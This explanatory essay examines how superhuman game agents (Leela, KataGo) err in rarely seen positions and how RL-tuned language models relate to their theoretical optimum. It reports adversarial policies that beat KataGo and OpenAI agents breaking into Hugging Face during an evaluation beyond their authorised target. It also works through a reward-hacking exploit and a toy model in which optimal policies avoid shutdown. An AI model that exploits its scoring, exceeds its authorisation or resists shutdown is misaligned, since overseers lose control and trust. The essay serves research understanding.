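Overall, the weak network got 10 per cent of the four-piece positions wrong, and the strong one 0.23 per cent. With search, the strong network got about one position in 29,000 wrong. Even without search, it made fewer mistakes than the weak one with search, so training had made much of the search unnecessary.

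The test gives every position the same weight, however rarely it comes up, so these figures aren't Leela's error rates in real games. A program could also pass the test without ever winning a game, by making moves that preserve the win but never giving checkmate. With a king and queen against a lone king, for example, a player can often move the queen around without spoiling the win. Haque and colleagues leave open how often Leela would preserve a win but take so long that the game ends in a draw under the fifty-move rule.

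### Which moves Leela gets wrong

Leela's network made more mistakes in rare kinds of position. With queen against rook, only 3.4 per cent of the tested positions are draws, and the network chose a losing move in about 2 per cent of those, compared with 0.25 per cent of positions overall. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate after the right or wrong choice, the network made more mistakes in groups with few positions. Its training may have included fewer such positions, though the researchers didn't check the training games.

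Search corrected every mistake whose consequences were only a few moves away. In one position, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy gave a1 a slightly higher probability, but the value output was much higher for the position after g1, so a few simulations were enough to correct the choice.

In another position, two king moves win, but both the policy and the value output favoured a third move that only draws. The search switched moves only after about 12,000 simulations.

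A small search sometimes chose a worse move than the policy alone. In one endgame with a pawn on each side, the policy gave the highest probability to the winning pawn move. But the value output was too high for a king move that only draws, so the search chose the king move at every setting up to 1,600 simulations. The search settled on the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations.

### Later measurements

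*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses a much simpler network and a different search method. The comparison covered 17 endgames with up to five pieces, using a 1 per cent sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Leela made a mistake in 1.3 per cent of winning positions and 1.1 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 per cent for Stockfish.

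The averages hide large differences. In drawn positions with a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela was wrong 3.6 per cent of the time and Stockfish 7.5 per cent. Some of Stockfish's mistakes would surprise a human player. When it had a queen and rook against a pawn and failed to choose a winning move, the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of cases, although a person would usually capture a lone pawn.

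In the four endgames where the researchers also allowed a search of up to 400 nodes (positions in the search tree), both programs made far fewer mistakes with it. However, the researchers set both programs to a rating of 2850, and an earlier version of Stockfish was rated above 3500 on popular lists, so the results probably understate how well Stockfish can play. Leela's error rate with queen against queen was about six times higher than in the 2021 test, so we shouldn't treat any of these figures as a fixed property of the program.

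In Go, players add stones instead of removing pieces, so nobody can build similar tablebases. But late in some games, the board divides into regions that don't affect one another, and a program can solve each region separately and combine the results exactly. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) used such a solver to test KataGo.

One test used 120 Go positions that White can win by half a point. Playing White against KataGo, the solver won all 120. When KataGo played White with a search of 100 nodes, it won 109. More search brought only small and inconsistent improvements on the puzzles. In one position with a single winning move, KataGo examined 200,000 nodes without finding it and estimated White's chance of winning at about a third, although White wins with perfect play.

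These puzzles are deliberately difficult, and half a point is the smallest possible margin, so KataGo would probably make fewer serious errors in typical endgames. Even so, more search doesn't remove mistakes in these Go positions as quickly or as fully as the chess results alone might have suggested.

### Nim and its exact rule

In Nim, anyone can calculate the perfect move in any position. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, we write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. Each column of the total is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, we get:

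| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total, called the nim-sum, is 2. If the nim-sum isn't zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here the only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

The opponent must now change one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and switching its digits in all the odd columns, which makes that heap smaller. An empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

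Zhou and Riis (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim from starting boards of five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added heaps of 11 and 13.

| Heaps | Possible positions | How often the value output identified the winner |
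|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

The policy output got worse in the same way. With five heaps it found the right move far more often than random choice would, but with seven it was hardly better than random. The starting board with seven heaps has three winning moves, and the program had identified none of them after four million simulations.

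### Why odd and even are hard to learn

Each column of the nim-sum depends on parity, which here means whether the number of 1s in the column is odd or even. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so seeing 19 of 20 random digits doesn't help us tell whether the number of 1s is odd. By contrast, half of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. A network learns through many small corrections, so it can find a rough pattern and refine it, but a partial view of a parity problem contains no such pattern.

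Self-play training adds another difficulty. The program labels every position in a game by who eventually won, but early in training both sides play badly, so many of the labels are wrong. Zhou and Riis cite earlier work in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network guessing parity at random.

The search then fails because it relies on the network. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy gave taking eight a probability of 97.4 per cent. The value output correctly rated taking eight as a losing move, but the search still tried the winning move only once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million.

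Two further experiments support the explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables for five heaps, the policy was about 80 per cent accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the network. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which does not require calculating parity, and the original program learned it within ten rounds of training.

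This is good evidence that parity causes much of the difficulty, at least with five heaps, but it doesn't show that no network can learn Nim. Zhou and Riis used one modest type of network that treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, and they acknowledge that they didn't try every design or training schedule. A programmer could write the nim-sum rule in a line of code, so the difficulty lies in learning the rule from positions and results.

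### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, while an *expert* makes the best move in every legal position. They compare a champion to a fighter who is unbeatable on open savannah and hopeless in the jungle, but can always choose where to fight.

Suppose a Nim board has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player should take both counters from the heap of two. Every heap then has one counter, so neither player has a real choice, and the first player wins. A program can become a champion at this game by memorising that move. An expert must also know what to do in other positions, such as when the heap of two and 57 single counters are left. If the number of single counters is odd, the right move is to take one counter from the heap of two, and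 if it is even, to take both.

A champion is like a policy that is optimal from one starting state, and an expert is like one that is optimal from every state.

Zhou and Riis measured progress towards champion play by rating each program against its own earlier versions. The seven-heap program's rating rose for about 420 rounds of training, although its network ended up judging positions no better than chance. The rising rating shows that the program became more competitive, but it's weak evidence of champion play, because a champion has to compete successfully against every opponent.

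Leela has similar blind spots. Zhou and Riis gave it a chess position designed to work like a small game of Nim, and its policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50 per cent. Its search corrected this almost immediately. But in a position from a game against Stockfish, Leela examined more than a million nodes without finding a forced checkmate in five moves. Zhou and Riis say that a traditional chess program would typically find the checkmate almost instantly.

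### Programs trained to beat KataGo

In a real game, the opponent also influences which positions arise. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first attack won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers easily blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result.

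The next attacker, trained against the protected version of KataGo, lured it into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring, which KataGo failed to save in time. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo stronger than any human. Without the protection, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined 10 million positions per move.

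The attacking programs lose to amateurs, who can't beat KataGo or a professional. Each attacker is something like an optimal policy for an environment where KataGo is the only opponent, and it generally plays badly against other opponents. But the cyclic attack also works against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker wasn't trained against, and human experts can learn it and use it to beat KataGo consistently.

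A program's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain against it beyond the result of perfect play. For the poker strategy of Bowling and colleagues, this is less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Nobody can calculate it exactly for KataGo, but it must be very large, because one attacker beats KataGo in nearly every game. Idealised forms of self-play converge in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training against copies of itself did not encourage strategies that lose to ordinary play.

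### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training in December 2022. The May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, but the researchers could retrain the attacker.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original network's design caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three systems, and cyclic attacks also worked against the transformer.

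The table combines their results with those from Wang and colleagues and from two web pages on the same research, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search. With the December 2023 network, 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
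| 2022, before any repair | original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | retrained cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
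| after nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It plays as if it could capture one stone in return, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The network's input includes which moves this rule makes illegal, so missing information doesn't cause the mistake.

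The repairs taught KataGo to resist the attacks it had trained on, and the newer attacks generally won less often than the original attack had against the unrepaired version. But KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than the danger of rings in general, and variations that look trivial to a human player fooled it again. Tseng and colleagues trained the last attacker in the series with about a quarter of the computation used to train the defended program.

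### Human players in 2026

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", making chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports him saying that this could work even if the program started with a nine-stone advantage. This was a remark in a livestream rather than a test, but it fits the published attacks.

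Beating these programs with normal play is much harder. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studied KataGo for months and then beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

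We can't infer from this match how far KataGo is from perfect play. Shin started the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points, so a perfect player might have lost it too. In the first game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell below 1 per cent, but it won because Shin made a serious error. Shin also thought KataGo took too few desperate risks when behind. Such risks can win games against a human, though they make no difference against a perfect opponent.

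### When search repairs a mistake

In the four-piece chess endgames, search removed 98.5 per cent of the strong network's mistakes, but the cyclic attack still won most games against the original KataGo even when KataGo used an enormous search. The difference may depend on how accurately the network evaluates positions a few moves later. If Leela's network misevaluates a move but correctly evaluates the resulting position as a draw, a short search will correct the mistake. In seven-heap Nim, the network can't evaluate the later positions accurately either, so the search has no reliable values to use until it gets close to the end of the game. Something similar probably happens with rings of stones in Go, where Tseng and colleagues suspect that, through self-play, KataGo learned a faulty way of determining whether a group is safe.

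A program can play far above human level and still choose wrong moves in many positions it seldom meets. Researchers can count those positions in chess endgames and Nim. In Go, they usually find one only when somebody trains another program to exploit the first or solves part of the board, so a program's record against ordinary opponents gives little idea of how many remain.

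## What game-playing agents show about the world outside games

Alex Turner and Richard Ngo both used games as examples in their exchange about optimal policies. Turner couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would open a game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't allow him a checkmate in two moves. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but he could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays it, such as that it won't take over the world. Both predictions are sound, and neither requires knowing an optimal policy. But they rely on different information, so they fail for different kinds of system.

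### Predicting Kasparov

Turner's prediction requires that Kasparov wants to win, that Turner can see a particular move would lose, and that Kasparov is good enough to see it too. A mate in two is easy to check, because once Turner has found his own first move, he only needs a mating answer to each of Kasparov's replies, and there are rarely more than a few dozen. Kasparov only has to play competently, not perfectly, so the prediction is very likely rather than certain. In 2006, for example, Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a mate in one against the program Deep Fritz.

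Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls agents that we can predict in this way "instrumentally efficient". In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Such an agent need not be optimal. Yudkowsky thinks an ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as efficient, while a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move.

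We can also predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines playing against IBM's chess program Deep Blue and guessing a probability for each of its possible moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to do far worse against Deep Blue. Because Deep Blue selects its moves in order to win, a move you thought unlikely is probably better than you realised, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

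This kind of prediction doesn't require the agent to be very intelligent. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

The prediction fails if we are wrong about the goal. In losing chess, where the aim is to get rid of all your pieces, Kasparov would give away his queen. Turner wanted to apply the same reasoning to shutdown, but there he doesn't know the agent's goal and relies instead on the claim that most goals favour staying on. He therefore can't be nearly as confident about shutdown as about chess unless he also knows which goals training tends to produce.

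Yudkowsky allows that we can also misjudge which option is better. If an agent's choice looks worse than our own idea, our idea may have a flaw or the agent's choice may have a hidden advantage. A novice who sees a grandmaster give up a queen may be watching a brilliant attack. In the real world, nobody can check every consequence of an action the way Turner can check every reply to a mate in two.

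A clever agent may also have options that we wouldn't recognise as good. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of eleventh-century people, who wouldn't understand from a sketch of an air conditioner that it could cool a house. But if the agent already has an option better than X, finding an even better one gives it no reason to choose X. We can therefore be more confident about what such an agent won't do than about what it will do.

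An agent can also be strong overall but weak at a particular kind of decision. KataGo is a superhuman Go program, but it has lost large rings of stones to attacks that much weaker human players can understand. Turner's assumption that a superintelligence can see any better policy we can see is plausible for a system that is better than us at everything. For a system with uneven skills, we need evidence of how well it makes the particular kind of decision.

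### Predicting AlphaStar

DeepMind trained AlphaStar on records of human games and then had it play against versions of itself. In 2019 it reached a higher rank than 99.8 per cent of active StarCraft II players. At each step it could choose from about 10^26 actions, but all of them were commands within the game, such as moving a unit or constructing a building, so it had no means of taking over the world. Its inputs described only the game, so it also had no way to learn about the world outside it.

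If we define the environment as StarCraft alone, AlphaStar and the optimal policy can both do nothing except issue game commands. AlphaStar is harmless because of that limit, not because it makes mistakes, so this version of the example gives us no reason to think that optimal policies are misleading about real AI systems.

The optimal policy may differ from AlphaStar's if the environment includes the computer that runs the game. According to Arbital, a perfect tic-tac-toe player is predictable only if it can't act outside the game, for example by using its transistors as a radio to get onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. In a less dramatic case from 2016, a human player, SethBling, used only the controls of *Super Mario World* to write a version of *Flappy Bird* into the console's memory.

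An optimal policy for the larger environment would use any such bug that raised its score, but to use one, AlphaStar would have had to stumble on it in training and earn reward from it. To judge how likely that is, we need to know how DeepMind trained the program, which a theorem about the optimum doesn't cover. Ngo's example supports his view here. Similarly, Arbital notes that a novice who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't overturn the board.

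The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models. People can connect the same language model to a puzzle game, a web browser or a command line, and the model was trained on text about all of them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that July.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Because OpenAI designed the test, it is limited evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere. The test also measures how often a model oversteps, whereas Ngo's claim was about what AlphaStar could do.

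The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #197* in December 2026 that anyone who claims AI will only do a fixed list of things is "reasoning from a bad premise". This criticism is too strong when applied to AlphaStar, but reasonable for a model with access to tools. Developers can still restrict what such a model can reach, but they can't assume, as Ngo could, that it wouldn't know what to do with more access.

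### Turning other tasks into games

A game gives a learning program fixed rules, an exact score, a perfect simulator, unlimited restarts and a closed set of actions. Most real tasks lack several of these, but methods developed for games can work very well in fields that have them.

Theorem proving has all five of these properties once mathematicians write their statements in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, treats each proof as a one-player game in the style of AlphaZero. A position is a list of things left to prove, a move is a step in the proof, and the program wins when Lean verifies the proof. The rules of logic never change, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest,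 though some took it days.

People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. The checker determines exactly whether a proof is valid, but only for the Lean statement. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof solves a different problem from the original.

Algorithm search can also have an exact score. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to suggest changes to a program, then runs each version and builds on those that score well. With a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, a computer can multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers using 49 multiplications. For complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. Anyone can check the new method with algebra, so the search didn't need a person to judge each attempt.

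The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues more generally that current reasoning models can automate a field if they already contain enough knowledge of it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It adds that collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive.

A precise number doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red toy brick on another brick. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the brick upside down, which raised that face without stacking anything. More training on that reward could have made the arm better at flipping the brick rather than stacking it.

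### Simulators and restarts

In an early version of AlphaStar's training, each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days. A physical robot can't practise at that speed without a simulator, and a bad enough attempt may destroy the robot.

Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to train a controller for an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The controller sets the voltages of the magnetic coils that hold and shape extremely hot gas. It worked on the real reactor without further training, which shows that such methods can control a difficult physical system.

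However, the simulator was unreliable under some conditions, so the researchers trained the controller to avoid those conditions by penalising it and ending simulated runs early. Training therefore searched for the best policy only among those that stayed within conditions the researchers trusted. The reactor might have performed better outside those conditions, but training in that simulator couldn't show how.

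Some physical processes are hard to simulate for long, however good the model is. The research organisation AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After twelve collisions, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 240 million (5^12), so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk.

This makes it impossible to plan a long sequence of bounces in advance, but a player can watch the ball and adjust. The thermostat works for the same reason, since it measures the room's temperature and doesn't have to forecast the weather. An imperfect simulator is therefore a bigger problem when the agent can't correct its mistakes in time.

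### Games without instructions

Game-playing programs usually know the rules or play a huge number of practice games. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests agents without either advantage. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls may include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the controls do or how to win.

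Each game begins with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers tried to reject levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 attempts, although some opening levels are easier. Algorithms that learn from random play, such as GORP, would therefore usually need far more attempts than a person does.

The scoring also discourages trial and error. In a preview competition that *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes, agents could take up to 96,000 steps per game, and the number of steps mattered only as a tiebreaker. In the final version, an agent that completes a level in *a* actions, when the human baseline is *h*, earns

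(h / a)²

for that level, up to a cap. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns 25 per cent and one that takes 100 earns 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight.

A score of 100 per cent doesn't mean the agent has found an optimal policy, because scores are relative to human performance, not to the fewest possible actions. That minimum would be an unfair standard for a player who doesn't know the rules. Suppose one of three identical doors leads to the exit. A player who knows the right door needs one attempt, but a newcomer needs two on average, however clever they are. The best policy for an unfamiliar game therefore depends on what the player should expect before starting.

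### The effect of the harness

At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
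|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The article also criticises comparisons between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

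OpenAI had found a similar effect with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also removed the oldest moves from the model's view as the record grew. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but this means only that at least two of about ten testers completed each one.

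These gains came from better memory, but a harness can also contain part of the solution. Researchers built one harness around a few of the public games, and with it Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize therefore bases its official scores on 55 unpublished games. Outside researchers generally have to work with the 25 public games, which are easier. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to model unfamiliar environments, used these public games.

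### From puzzle games to practical tasks

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a later version was the first model to reach 100 per cent. The score doesn't include the computation used for reasoning, which would count under a theory of bounded optimality. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

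In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote its own models of the games. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols and a third to check those predictions against what happened. A capable agent can therefore sometimes build a simulator from its own observations, without people having to supply one. But these games are deterministic and small enough for a short program to reproduce, unlike the world in the big-world argument. They also have an exact win condition and a closed set of actions, which most practical tasks lack. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

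Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested whether a change that helps agents in games also helps them elsewhere. Rodionov instructed agents to stop and report when they ran into difficulty. A script then sent them a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue, but no advice about the task. The change raised mean ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and reasoning effort, and usually helped in a set of mazes too. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, it slightly raised some scores and slightly lowered others.

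Rodionov also had a script restart each lost game. The agent already had instructions for doing this itself, so Rodionov told it not to use the restart command. This change closed between 34 and 60 per cent of the gap between the general agent and one designed for ARC-AGI-3.

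## Language models trained on rewards: the optimum on paper and the behaviour observed

Developers often train language models with an objective whose optimal policy has an exact formula. We can therefore work out what perfect training would produce for given rewards and compare it with how trained models behave.

In this setting, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. A reward function scores each answer. It may be a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The objective usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) explains that this reference is normally the model at the start of this stage of training.

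### The formula

For a prompt x, let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y | x) the probability that the reference policy gives it, and r(x, y) its reward. Training aims to maximise

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference rarely gives. The number β, which is greater than zero, sets the weight of the penalty.

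*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the optimum with calculus. If we add a little probability to answer y, the objective changes at the rate

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β.

At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every answer. Otherwise we could do better by moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

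π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the normaliser Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model asked to write a program has three possible answers: a wrong program, a correct program, and an exploit that tricks the scoring software into giving a very high score. The table shows the optimal policy for three values of β.

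| Answer | Reward | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong program | 0 | 90% | 76.9% | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| correct program | 1 | 9% | 12.7% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| exploit | 5 | 1% | 10.4% | 56.5% | 99.3% |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.24 and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48. They add up to about 2.63, so the optimal policy chooses the exploit about 56 per cent of the time. At β = 0.5, it does so about 99 per cent of the time. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy writes the correct program less often, although the correct program still earns a higher reward than the wrong one.

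This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The penalty limits it only if β is large enough relative to the extra reward from the exploit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the kinds of answer the reward model was trained on.

### Near-optimal answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the formula in another way. It rewrites the objective as β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals π\*. The objective therefore has exactly one optimal policy, whereas an ordinary MDP can have several.

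The rearrangement also shows how close a near-optimal policy must be to the optimum. If a policy falls short by ε, its divergence from π\* is ε/β. By Pinsker's inequality, no answer's probability can then differ from its optimal value by more than √(ε/2β). With β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.02, this limit is 10 percentage points, so the policy must still use the exploit at least 46 per cent of the time.

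In the earlier two-state example, a policy could earn almost as much reward as the optimal one while doing the opposite. A strong penalty rules this out, but with β = 0.001 the same shortfall of 0.02 gives no useful bound. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so a policy that is nearly optimal on average could still behave very differently on a rare prompt.

The optimum also depends heavily on the reference policy. According to *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. In practice, language models give almost every answer some probability, but it can be extremely small for a long answer.

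*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) notes that physicists use the same kind of formula, with energy in place of negative reward. It is also the Boltzmann rule from the earlier Pac-Man example, except that the options no longer start out equal. This inequality weakens the argument from retargetability, which relies on being able to swap rewards between outcomes. Suppose the reference policy accepts shutdown 99 per cent of the time. At β = 1, resisting needs about 4.6 more reward than accepting before the optimal policy resists more often than not. If the rewards are 0 and 1, the policy nearly always accepts shutdown, whichever option gets the 1.

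### Why nobody computes it exactly

To calculate Z(x), we would have to add up a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible answers that are 100 tokens long.

We can still compare two answers, because the normaliser cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. At β = 1, the exploit is (0.01/0.09) × e⁴ ≈ 6.1 times as likely as the correct program, whatever other answers exist. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses this cancellation to train a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without a separate reward model.

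Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over answers from the reference policy, so we could also try to estimate it from a sample of those answers. But rare answers with high rewards can dominate the average. In the example at β = 0.5, Z is about 222, and nearly all of it comes from the exploit. A sample of 50 answers has a 61 per cent chance of missing the exploit, in which case the estimate is typically about 1.6.

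If we know the highest possible reward, we can sample from the exact optimum without knowing Z. We draw answers from the reference policy one at a time and keep each with probability exp((r − highest reward)/β). At β = 1, we would always keep the exploit, but keep the correct program only 1.8 per cent of the time and the wrong one 0.7 per cent. We would need about 56 attempts on average to get an answer. The method is practical here because the reference policy produces the exploit 1 per cent of the time, but it would be useless if the only high-reward answer appeared once in 10^20 attempts.

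Developers instead have the model generate answers, score them and adjust the network. This process can miss an exploit that would dominate the optimum. Suppose an exploit with a reward of 5 has a reference probability of one in a billion, and all other rewards are at most 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the exploit almost every time. A training run that samples 1,024 answers per step would take about a million steps to sample it once, unless other changes to the network made it more likely. This example supports Ngo's complaint that a theory of the optimum leaves out how an algorithm learns.

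### A chatbot that can only write text

The formula treats an answer as a single action, leaving no later steps in which an agent could gain or lose power. A conversation has later steps, but whether they create a drive for power depends on what we model as the state. Turner discussed this in an online debate about the power-seeking theorems, where a critic gave the example of a sales chatbot.

Suppose the state consists only of the text so far, and the chatbot can keep writing even after the customer has closed the window. In a small example, the chatbot sends three messages, each "yes" or "no", and we ignore the customer's replies. There are eight possible transcripts, four beginning with each word. If we give the transcripts eight different rewards at random, the best transcript is equally likely to begin with either word. Both openings leave the same number of options, so optimal policies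 have no general tendency to prefer either.

The same is true of longer messages, including one that would help the chatbot take control of computers. In the text-only model, such a message doesn't let the chatbot write anything it couldn't have written anyway.

Now suppose the conversation ends for good if the chatbot opens with "no". That opening leaves one possible transcript, while "yes" leaves four, so "yes" is best for 80 per cent of reward orderings. Optimal policies again tend to avoid shutdown, because the agent can now lose options.

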